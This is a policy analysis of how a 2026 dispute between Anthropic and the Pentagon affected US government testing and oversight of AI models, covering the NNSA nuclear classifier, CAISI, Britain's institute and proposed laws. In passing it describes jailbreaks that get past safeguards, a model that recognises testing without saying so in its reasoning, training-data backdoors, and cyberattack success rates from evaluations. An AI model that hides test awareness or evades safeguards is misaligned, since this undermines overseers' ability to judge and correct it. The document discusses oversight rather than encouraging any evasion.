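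These numbers are small for companies of this size. Google alone employs well over 150,000 people, although far fewer of them build AI models. The government lost nobody directly, because the people who resigned worked for its suppliers. The more likely harm, which Hirschman described, is that officials will get their advice from people less inclined to raise problems if the engineers most troubled by military uses leave the companies that still serve the military. Nobody has shown that this has happened. Kalinowski ran robotics, and there is no sign that she advised the Department.

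### Advice from people with something to sell

Defenders of the exclusion can fairly question the value of a supplier's advice. An engineer whose employer wants the next contract has a reason to play down a model's faults and to recommend tools that only that employer sells. Amodei's warning about lethal autonomous warfare is more credible than most such advice because Anthropic lost business over it. But the warning also supported the company's position in a negotiation, and a developer known for caution stands to gain when officials worry about danger.

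The conflict may extend beyond a company's own staff. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) reported that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn about AI's possible harms. Such backing doesn't make a warning false, but when three groups with overlapping backers give an official the same warning, their opinions aren't independent.

Excluding Anthropic does not address conflicts of interest at the other suppliers. OpenAI's engineers with security clearances will advise the government on OpenAI's own product. A Tech Force recruit who hopes to work at Palantir in two years has a reason to be lenient with Palantir now. Recusal rules and advice from several competing companies would reduce this bias more than excluding one company does.

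The government can also get help from people who don't sell to it. In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, announced a Washington institute to connect AI developers with national security agencies. Isaac Harris, a Navy veteran and former adviser to the defence secretary, will lead the institute. The non-profit's new president helped to train Grok at xAI, so the government can draw on experience of building advanced models without a supply contract. But the physicists who assessed missile defence in 1987 could see classified research, and outside AI experts will need similar access, because even thorough tests of a finished model may not show what its developer trained it on.

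### Pay, job cuts and the missing data

The government was losing AI experts long before its dispute with Anthropic. The Trump administration quickly pushed out most of the AI specialists hired under President Biden, leaving agencies more dependent on costly outside companies, according to a report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired by Biden* (2025). Federal agencies shed more than 300,000 jobs of all kinds in 2025, and the administration set out to recruit 1,000 technologists, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Partners With AI Firms to Build Tech Talent Pipeline* (2025). Pay is an older problem. Lynne Parker, who worked on AI policy in Trump's first term, warned of a talent shortage and said private laboratories lured experts away with much higher wages, according to Lawfare.

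All of this probably took more expertise from the state than the end of one supplier's contracts did. It also makes the loss of any supplier harder to absorb, because an agency with two specialists may have relied on the supplier's engineers for most of what it knew, while one with 50 will barely notice their absence.

Better records could separate these causes. The most useful staffing records would be monthly counts of AI specialists in each agency, with their previous employers and reasons for leaving. Suppose agencies that relied on Claude lost 20% of their specialists in the year after the ban, and similar agencies that used other models lost 12%. Pay and government-wide cuts would then probably explain the 12%, and the break could account for at most the other eight percentage points. Even that comparison would be rough, because agencies that adopted Claude early may employ the people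 private companies most want to hire.

Job application records would show whether Burns was an isolated case. If former Anthropic staff got government offers as often as former OpenAI and Google staff before February 2026, but much less often than they did afterwards, the quarrel would be the obvious explanation. If all three groups turned down more offers, pay or a general distaste for the administration would be a better explanation.

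Learning by use is the easiest to measure, because an agency can test its own people. It could give analysts 100 answers from the model they work with, 20 of them containing planted errors, and count how many errors they catch. It could run this test before a change of model, one month after and six months after. A drop that disappeared by the sixth month would mean that the switch had caused only a temporary loss of familiarity. If analysts were still missing more errors than before the switch, the agency would have a reason to bring in someone who knows the new model well, preferably from outside the company that sells it.

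## Effects on the government's testing of AI models

Governments use model evaluation, which is structured testing of what a model can do and how it behaves, to find out how much a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a power company. Checking how many errors analysts catch doesn't show this. Testers depend on developers for access, so under premise 4 a government would lose some of its ability to test models when a supplier leaves government work. In 2026 the US government stopped one valuable testing project with Anthropic but kept its main testing agreement with the company. Most of the other damage to the government's testing had little to do with the dispute.

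### What a government tester needs

Testers need access to a model before its public release. If they discover on release day that it can help design a pathogen, they can warn people, but they cannot stop the first users from getting that help.

Government testers also need versions of models that the public never gets. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block others, so a tester with only the public version may learn how good the safeguards are but not what the model could do without them. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms, Mythos 5 for a few vetted partners and Fable 5 for everyone. When Fable's filters detect a risky request about cybersecurity, they normally pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the accompanying safety report, describes a test in which models tried to turn known crashes in the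 Firefox browser into working attacks. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of its 250 attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. A government that tested only Fable would probably have seen a result close to the lower figure and badly underestimated what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model.

Testing the finished product still matters, because its safeguards are the ones that have to work. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute was unable to verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had dealt with an earlier problem and that its own outside testers had found no serious cyber jailbreaks (ways of getting past the safeguards) that still worked. Those claims may be true, but the public had only OpenAI's word for them.

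Skilled staff then have to interpret the results. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that evaluators must read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly, found the answer by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Anthropic found significant rates of this awareness in Mythos 5, which didn't always mention it in its written reasoning.

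Staff are the main expense in the government's testing of AI models. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, of which $195,200 is salary. It proposes an $84 million annual budget for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, and its method implies that just under $6 million of that budget would pay for computing power.

Some of the knowledge needed to test AI models is secret. A model's answer about nuclear weapons may sound alarming but be useless, or look harmless but supply the one step a weapons programme is missing. Only people who know how the weapons work can reliably tell the difference, and the law restricts what they can tell a private company.

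### The nuclear work that stopped

The clearest loss of 2026 was in testing AI models for nuclear risks. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for US nuclear weapons, began testing Claude in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the testing took place in a top secret environment. NNSA staff acted as a red team, playing attackers who tried to get dangerous information out of the model.

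After a year, they also began to build a defence. According to Anthropic, the NNSA listed signs that distinguish conversations about developing nuclear weapons from those about energy, medicine or policy, and wrote the list at a classification level it could share. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. Because the NNSA couldn't share its secrets and Anthropic couldn't share its users' conversations, they tested the classifier on hundreds of invented prompts. It caught 94.8% of the weapons queries, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

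Those three figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts concerned weapons, whereas such conversations are rare in real use. The classifier raised no false alarms in the test, but the test included fairly few harmless prompts. When Anthropic ran the classifier on real conversations, it flagged some that were only about news from the Middle East. A second step, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red team, whose members didn't know it was running.

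After Trump's order of 27 February 2026, the NNSA told its teams to "pause work" it funded that used Anthropic's AI, and it issued stop-work orders to the company, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. It isn't clear whether the orders covered the red teaming, other projects or both. A spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). Claude was also available across Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory with nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). Anthropic was also a partner in the Genesis Mission, the department's programme to bring AI into scientific research.

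Judge Lin's injunction of 26 March blocked the ban and restored the earlier position, but agencies could still make any lawful choice that had been open to them before the ban. The NNSA could have resumed the work then, but no public record shows whether it did. It lost about a month of work if it resumed promptly. If it never resumed, its specialists have had no joint project for examining the Mythos models, which Anthropic announced after the stop-work orders and which are far more capable than the versions the NNSA knew.

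The classifier could keep running after the orders, because Anthropic was running it on its own systems. But without the NNSA, the company can't easily update the list of warning signs or find out whether a new model knows anything an older one didn't. Anthropic had also planned to share its method with other developers, so the NNSA could build a similar filter with OpenAI or Google. That would make those companies' models safer, but officials still wouldn't learn what Claude can do.

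Premise 4 holds for this project for the period when work was stopped. But the stoppage was a case of exclusion, like the bans at other civilian agencies, because neither of Anthropic's disputed limits concerned detecting nuclear misuse.

### The agreements that survived

CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, kept its testing agreement with Anthropic when several other offices of the department removed the company's products from their systems in early March 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed in August 2024 to let CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, test their models for national security risks before release.

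In May the department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release and to do related research. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson said the Anthropic and OpenAI partnerships were "ongoing", under terms the government had renegotiated to reflect the president's AI plan and the commerce secretary's instructions.

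The government had stopped buying from Anthropic but kept its right to test the company's models. On paper, CAISI could test more developers after the break than before it. The new ones included xAI, whose Grok had entered the classified networks under a contract that nobody outside has seen. If CAISI uses the agreement well, officials could learn more about one of Claude's replacements than they knew when the Department chose it.

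These agreements don't cover everything the Department needs to know. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to its official page under its new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is responsible for unclassified evaluations and is meant to concentrate on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Finding that Grok can help a hacker does not show how often it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. The agreements are also voluntary, so a developer that falls out with the government can withdraw.

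Access was also uneven across the government. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect power grids and water systems, still didn't have Mythos weeks after its release, according to IFP. The Next Web (2026) reported that CISA was among the agencies testing the model by late June. The ban may have contributed to the delay, but Anthropic was also restricting access because of the model's hacking abilities.

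### Power over a barred supplier

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it stated that it created no licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). It also told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities.

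Ten days later the administration ordered Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, KIRO 7 reported. US export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even if that person is in the United States. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide, probably because it had no reliable way to check every user's nationality. The Next Web traced the order to a dispute over a reported jailbreak, separate from the quarrel with the Pentagon. Users regained access to the models on 1 July. The National Security Agency had permission to keep using Mythos on classified networks throughout.

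This episode is strong evidence that a state can keep its influence over a developer after it stops being a customer. Export controls don't depend on a procurement contract, and the government used them to take a company's best models off the market for nearly three weeks. It also influenced favoured suppliers, as when OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at its request. Lawfare's analysis calls the overall result a licensing system in practice.

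Oversight also requires the state to judge risks well, and the episode provides much less evidence about whether it can. If government testers had confirmed that the jailbreak gave anyone access to Mythos's hacking abilities, suspending the models while Anthropic fixed it would be a reasonable response. If officials acted mainly because relations with the company had broken down, the order would show that the government had power over the company but used little judgement about risk. Outsiders can't tell which happened without the test results. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials were withholding information on how the wider testing system works.

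### Money, publication and leadership

CAISI had problems that would have limited its testing even without Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. In the 2026 financial year it had about $15 million, from a $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. IFP estimated that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan sets out for it.

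Those totals overstate the funding gap for testing alone. IFP's $84 million also covers technical standards, international negotiations and work with industry, and the think tank was arguing for a larger budget. Its cheaper version, which would run basic evaluations for the gravest risks, would cost $26 million, which was $11 million more than CAISI had. The president has requested $27 million for 2027, which would close that gap if Congress agreed, but officials prepared the request before they had seen what Mythos could do.

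CAISI had also stopped publishing its research by November, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Earlier, on 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials about reports that the centre had been directed to stop publishing its findings on advanced models, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He argued that its published research on security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had helped businesses avoid them.

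The halt may not have been complete. NIST's page lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so the centre must have finished that work no earlier than two weeks before Budd's letter. Either the halt took effect later than the reports suggested, or Chinese models were exempt. An exemption would leave the public with government findings on foreign models but none on the American models that US agencies use.

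There are good reasons to keep some results secret, since a detailed account of how to get past Fable's filters would help attackers do it. The executive order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share classified cyber assessments with developers and researchers, which could protect such details while still getting them to people who can fix the problem. But the agency is part of the Department that excluded Anthropic and relies on Anthropic's competitors. If the agency alone controls the findings, legislators can't easily check whether it holds Anthropic and its competitors to the same standard.

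CAISI's leadership was unstable as well. Officials confirmed on 20 July that Chris Fall, the director chosen after Collin Burns, was leaving, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director, so a small and contested unit competes with the rest of NIST for one person's attention.

The White House was meanwhile taking a larger role. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to co-manage the centre, according to a report in The Information summarised by Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Budd addressed his letter to the same two men. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report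 to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Supporters think this could bring the testers more influence and perhaps more money. A warning about a dangerous model is more useful if it reaches the people who can act on it. Critics worry that political staff will soften or suppress inconvenient findings. That worry is more serious here because the White House was publicly feuding with one of the developers whose models the centre tests. A finding that Claude was safer than its replacements would embarrass the officials who had ordered the change, and an unfavourable finding about Claude would be harder to trust if it came from an office they controlled.

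### Britain's institute

Britain's AI Security Institute is the most useful comparison. CAISI's $10 million appropriation is about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget, according to the Associated Press, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. The British institute says it has more than 100 technical staff.

| | CAISI | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan in 2026 | About $80 million, implied by ABC News |
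| Technical staff that budget could pay for at IFP's rate, with nothing left for other costs | 28, or 43 with the loan | About 228 |
| Access to Anthropic's models | Testing agreement, renegotiated by May 2026 | Early versions of Mythos 5 |
| Public findings on Mythos 5 | No section of its own in Anthropic's system card | Cyber abilities, safeguards and behaviour |

IFP says the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI evaluation as Britain does. That figure looks too high. The US federal government spends roughly four times as much as the British government, so Britain's $80 million would scale up to a little over $300 million. Even that is more than 20 times what CAISI had in 2026.

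The British findings on Mythos 5 show what a larger budget can buy. The institute built simulated computer networks and had the model attack them. On one that imitates a company with weak security, Mythos 5 completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts. No model has completed the attack on another network, which has antivirus software and other basic defences, although the best attempts reached step 21 of 23. Mythos 5 also failed to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which the earlier Mythos Preview had managed in three of ten attempts. The institute concluded that the new model could attack small, poorly defended networks once it was inside them.

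Six successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, so an agency deciding how urgently to warn small businesses would want many more runs. Each run costs money for computing and for the people who check what happened.

Anthropic's system card has four sections on the British institute's work and none on CAISI's. CAISI may have tested Mythos 5 and kept the results private, so the difference doesn't show that CAISI lacked access. The British institute's experience with GPT-5.5 shows that money doesn't guarantee access. Its access to American models also depends partly on the US government. The June order against foreign nationals would have stopped British testers from using Mythos 5 too, unless it exempted them.

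### The Pentagon's own tests

The Department of Defense, unlike CAISI, has to judge whether a model is reliable enough for a particular military job. Its evaluators and the cloud providers tested each new version of Claude before anyone used it in operations. In June 2025 Claude also received the highest US security approvals for cloud systems handling unclassified data. Such approvals show that a service protects the information people put into it, but not that its answers are correct.

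The Department ran its own tests of new model versions, so it can continue testing without Anthropic. It can give the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and compare the results with its earlier ones for Claude. Judge Lin noted that the government's record didn't discuss this testing or explain why it would fail to reveal the hidden biases that officials feared in Claude.

Developers can't do this testing for the Department. Anthropic concedes in its system card that its limited view of government use makes it harder to test models in realistic enough conditions before release. It was discussing backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an outside attacker might plant through a model's training data, but the problem is general. A developer that doesn't know which maps, sensor reports and abbreviations an analyst will give a model can't reproduce the analyst's work in a test.

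The harder part is operational testing, in which ordinary military users try a system under conditions close to real ones. In 1983 Congress created an independent office for this, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, so that the people buying weapons wouldn't be the only judges of whether the weapons worked. In a memorandum of 28 May 2025, Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 people to about 45 and its contractor support ended. He said a review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and the Department expected the changes to save about $300 million a year.

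Hegseth's concern about speed was legitimate, because soldiers can die waiting for equipment as well as from equipment that fails. But the cut left fewer independent testers just before the Department began using many more AI models. The office concentrates on programmes it has selected for oversight, and a new model inside an existing platform such as Maven might not get a separate operational test.

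Suppose a test team evaluates one developer's model, and the developer releases a new version every three months, so the team has to do four evaluations a year. With four developers on the same schedule, it has to do 16. If the team also loses half its staff, each evaluation gets an eighth of the staff time it had before. The team could save some time by reusing test questions and scoring the answers with software. It can't save as much time on exercises with troops, which are the best way to find out whether a tired analyst will notice when a new model reports a vehicle that isn't there.

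The Department's pride in speed adds to the concern about testing. It claimed to have integrated a new version of Gemini in four days. That may be enough time for automated tests, especially if evaluators had the model earlier, but not for a serious trial with military units. The Department published a comparison of replacement models based on users' preferences, but it has released no error rates that would show whether more rigorous tests followed.

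### How much of the weakness comes from exit

Two of the largest problems predate Anthropic's break with the Pentagon, so the company's exit did not cause them. Hegseth cut the operational test office nine months before the break, and Congress had already settled CAISI's 2026 budget. The Pentagon would have had the same shortage of testers if it had kept Claude on Anthropic's terms.

The publication halt and the White House's growing role came after the break, but there is no good evidence that the break caused them. A more likely cause is alarm about models that can hack into computer systems, which gave officials a reason to classify results and to want testers close at hand. The dispute may have affected leadership, if the Washington Post was right that officials removed Burns because he had worked for Anthropic, but that would not explain Fall's resignation.

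The nuclear work is therefore the only known testing capacity that the government lost directly through the break. How much this loss matters depends on what happened after 26 March. A month's pause would matter little, but a permanent end would be serious because no amount of funding for CAISI's unclassified tests can replace the judgement of people who know how nuclear weapons work.

Exit also did indirect harm, because the Department had to evaluate several unfamiliar models within months. Officials wanted more than one supplier, so they would have had to do some of this work anyway, but keeping Claude would have let them add the others gradually. The rush might have been only an inconvenience if the testers had been well funded and independent, but half the operational test staff had gone, so it made undetected faults in the replacements more likely.

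## Ways to keep oversight when a cautious supplier leaves

Much of the harm when a cautious supplier leaves arises because limits on the government, and some of what officials know about AI, depend on one company's contract. Congress, federal agencies and the White House all put forward measures in 2026 that could reduce this dependence, although most also had other aims.

### Limits in law

A law restricting what agencies may do with AI would make premise 2 false, because the same limit would apply whichever company supplied the model. In the first case of the earlier calculation, exit raised misuse from 0.90*M* to 0.95*M*. If a law prevented 10% of misuse under any supplier, as the departing supplier's limits did, misuse after exit would be 0.855*M*, and exit would no longer do harm in this way.

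The most likely way to put oversight rules into law is the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the annual bill that sets defence policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the draft calls for weapons that let commanders "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Operators would need to be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Department would have to log failures and near misses. The draft would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

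These rules would strengthen oversight more than they would restrain the use of AI weapons. Anthropic's contract prohibited lethal autonomous warfare, whereas the Senate draft largely accepts such weapons and urges the Department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is loose and already appears in Directive 3000.09. But records of how a system chose its targets would give an inspector general evidence that Anthropic's clause could not provide.

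The draft would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Read literally, that covers the search of a million phones described earlier, even though the unit bought the data. But Liang found the text less specific on surveillance than rival Democratic bills, which leaves lawyers more room to argue about what it covers. An amendment proposed in June and posted by the House Rules Committee (2026) shows how bought data might not be covered. Its list of AI risks includes surveillance that implicates "the Fourth Amendment or applicable Federal privacy law", and the Supreme Court has not decided whether buying location records implicates the Fourth Amendment.

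The House version defers more to the Pentagon. It gives the Department a year to update its own policy, which must include procedures for identifying who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had only passed committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). The text was apparently still open to change on 12 November, when *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026) described a fight over an unrelated provision.

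The executive can change the rules itself. On 5 June Trump ordered the Department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. Earlier defence acts require the Department to brief Congress on any change to the directive, and to report any waiver of it, within 30 days. Legislators should therefore learn about looser rules, but possibly only after they take effect.

Even a strict statute needs someone to enforce it. The Senate draft assigns the testing of autonomous systems to the Department's operational test office, which has already lost about half its staff. The Pentagon has also proposed cutting the office's budget by two thirds. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a separate bipartisan bill that would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. Officials could learn more about the models they use as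 a result, but suppliers would be free to ignore the guidance.

### Testing agreements that outlast a contract

Premise 4 is weaker if officials can keep studying a developer's models after they stop buying them. In February, Trump banned agencies from using Anthropic's technology, and testing a model is a way of using it. The nuclear weapons agency paused its work, while CAISI's testing agreement stayed in place. Testing agreements should therefore state that they don't depend on any purchase, and any future ban should exempt evaluation. Classified projects need this protection most, because few other agencies have the expertise to take them over.

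The government has already partly separated testing from procurement. Fortune (2026) reported that the voluntary testing in the June executive order would involve companies including Anthropic, which was then suing the government. CAISI also seems to have tested Anthropic's newest model days before officials forced it offline, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The law firm Skadden advised developers in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) to consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access.

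All of this depends on developers' consent, so one that quarrels with the White House can withdraw. Outsiders can't easily check the terms either. Transformer reported that in May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the part of its website describing the agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft.

The Pentagon's own testing has a firmer basis, because the 2026 defence act requires it regardless of who supplies the model. A team from across the Department must finish a standard framework for assessing AI models by 1 June 2027. The Department then has until 1 January 2028 to assess its major systems, when OpenAI's classified agreement will be almost two years old. Basumallik and colleagues point out that a "major" system must have at least 500 users a year. A targeting tool with 40 expert users might therefore escape assessment, even though a mistake in it could do more harm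 than one in an office assistant with 100,000 users.

### A legal basis and a larger budget for CAISI

A better-funded CAISI would also weaken premise 4, because the state would have experts who don't depend on any supplier's goodwill. No statute currently sets out the centre's duties, and neither developers nor other agencies have to act on its findings. Transformer found that the centre played only a peripheral part in the decision to force Anthropic's models offline.

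The House Science Committee considered a remedy, the AI Security and Innovation Act, in the last week of June. The bill would write CAISI's existing role into law, raise its funding to $20 million and commission a study on moving it out of NIST. Some members wanted more money, but a House rule barred them from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. At the staffing cost the Institute for Progress uses, $20 million would pay for 57 technical employees if the centre spent nothing on computing or anything else. That amount is $7 million less than the president requested for 2027.

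A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, has told lawmakers that CAISI would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The draft would also override some state AI laws, and most Democrats withdrew their support because of this. Transformer reported in the summer that nobody had yet introduced the draft as a bill and that its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately.

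A statute would make it harder for a later administration to abolish CAISI, and the stability might attract better staff, but it would not necessarily make the centre independent. According to Transformer, the White House removed Collin Burns after four days. It would keep that power unless Congress limited the grounds for dismissing a director. Congress could also require CAISI to publish its findings or send them to a committee. Otherwise, legislators might never see the better reports that a larger staff could produce.

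### Several suppliers and portable systems

Having several suppliers strengthens premise 1, because the government can always carry on when one leaves. If extra suppliers raise the chance of a replacement from 95% to 100%, misuse after exit in the first case rises from 0.95*M* to *M*. The increase over the 0.90*M* expected if the cautious supplier stays therefore doubles, from 0.05*M* to 0.10*M*. The benefit of extra suppliers is that they help avoid a rushed changeover, in which testers have too little time and analysts don't yet know the new model's mistakes.

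To keep oversight when a supplier leaves, an agency must be able to move its work between models. The General Services Administration's draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would require suppliers to use open data formats and standard connections, and to let agencies export their files and past conversations. Suppliers would also have to make a reasonable effort to offer 30 days' access to a major new version before withdrawing the old one. An agency could use a similar overlap when it changes suppliers, giving both models the same questions and showing analysts where the answers differ.

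The June memorandum that ordered the directive's revision also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to update their buying rules so they could quickly adopt advanced models from several vendors. That deadline fell in early October, about eight months before the Department's assessment framework is due. Basumallik and colleagues doubt that the two efforts will fit together. They also quote the line in Hegseth's January strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If the Department follows that strategy, portability may just let it install poorly tested models faster.

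### A standard clause for federal purchases

The same draft clause would have set terms for AI bought through GSA, mostly by civilian agencies. A standard clause can make premise 2 false by giving every supplier the same limits, but it can do this by either adding or removing limits. GSA's first version, released in March 2026, removed limits. It gave the government a licence to use a system "for any lawful Government purpose" and overrode conflicting terms in a supplier's policies. Under it, a system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of those policies.

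The draft would have required the removal of any filter that enforced a supplier's usage policy. Its effect on trained refusals was less clear, because it also stated that suppliers did not have to retrain their models. Agencies could also negotiate different terms for a particular order, so a sympathetic agency could still have accepted a supplier's limits.

The draft would have weakened supervision by suppliers and strengthened supervision by the government. Its "eyes off" rules would have let a supplier's staff look at government data only when strictly necessary, making it harder to investigate misuse. Agencies would have gained the right to run their own tests at any time, and suppliers would have had to report within seven days any change that materially weakened a model's safety guardrails. Officials rather than the company would have judged the model, which is close to what supporters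 of elected authority want.

After protests from industry, GSA issued a narrower version in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the government's licence would now cover only the purposes defined in each contract. An agency that bought a model to summarise benefit claims could not rely on that licence to use it for tracking people. The revision leaves more room for limits than the March draft, but it doesn't entitle a supplier to insist on any. The law firm's account of the changes does not mention the ban on policy-based refusals, so the revised clause may still contain it.

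GSA took comments on the new version of the clause until early August. Whatever it decides, the clause won't change the Pentagon's own classified agreements, where the dispute began. GSA can also rewrite the clause without Congress's approval, so a single revision could loosen the terms for every supplier.

### Outside audits under the White House Accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI) with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Dates followed in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

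| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those safeguards, and try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying |

The audits could weaken premise 4, because they apply to Anthropic whether or not any agency buys Claude. But the developer hires the auditor, and a committee of the developer's board oversees the findings. The state learns the results only if the company or the auditor shares them. An audit of a developer's safeguards also won't show how the Department uses a model. Four of the eight companies that Warren listed as having classified agreements (Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Reflection) are not signatories.

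There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet every date in the table before its auditor had found anything. The Accord also doesn't specify who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, noted that it defines neither the necessary qualifications nor independence, and has no rules for conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's controls and then approve them. Another auditor argued in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. As in Akerlof's used-car problem, developers have little reason to pay for a strict audit if outsiders can't tell it from a lenient one.

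Both writers work for firms that sell audits and would gain from rules that favour established companies. Their criticism is still easy to verify against the Accord's text. The Obernolte and Trahan draft would address part of the criticism by having CAISI oversee the licensing of auditors, though developers could still ignore the auditors' recommendations.

### What a developer can do

None of these measures was fully in place in February 2026, and most still aren't. Until they are, a developer that receives an "any lawful use" demand has four main options.

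| Option | Access for the developer and officials | Voice | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the term | Full | Private objections, with no contract limit behind them | Its promises depend on the buyer's restraint |
| Stay with narrow limits | Full, if the buyer agrees | Strongest, since it can cite the contract | High if the limits are clear and someone checks them |
| Sell only defensive or testing services | Partial | Good on cyber security, weak on weapons and surveillance | High unless the buyer turns the service to other uses |
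| Leave with an orderly handover | Ends after the changeover, apart from separate testing | Public only | High, because the developer gave up revenue |

A developer that agrees to let the government use its models for any lawful purpose keeps its engineers in contact with the officials who run the models. The engineers can warn about faults and train the model to handle dangerous requests carefully. This contact is more useful if the developer can see how the customer uses the model, as OpenAI says it can. But once the developer has accepted every lawful use, it has little to bargain with except the quality of its product.

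Anthropic tried to remain a supplier while keeping narrow limits on use, and was willing to adapt the rest of its usage policies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. R Street Institute's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem* considers it reasonable that the company insisted on binding language, since the Pentagon said it wanted neither of the uses Anthropic sought to rule out. Its claim that OpenAI then won the same two protections is overstated, because OpenAI's weapons clause applies only where another rule already requires human control. Keeping a cautious supplier under narrow, binding limits does the most for oversight, but the buyer can refuse those terms, as the Pentagon did.

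A developer could sell only defensive or testing services, much as Anthropic did with Mythos. Officials kept learning from a leading developer, and neither side had to settle the dispute over weapons. This limit is hard to maintain because the same discovery can help repair a system or attack it, and the National Security Agency reportedly used Mythos for both purposes. A developer could instead only help government testers, as Anthropic did with the nuclear classifier, but it would then have almost no say over the models that soldiers use.

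Amodei offered an orderly handover before the ban. A good handover would include a list of the old model's known failures, the test questions that exposed them, and a few months of running both models side by side. Less expertise would be lost than in an abrupt exit, and the developer would keep its reputation for meaning what it says. But a handover requires the government's cooperation, and the developer can't stop the government from punishing it as well.

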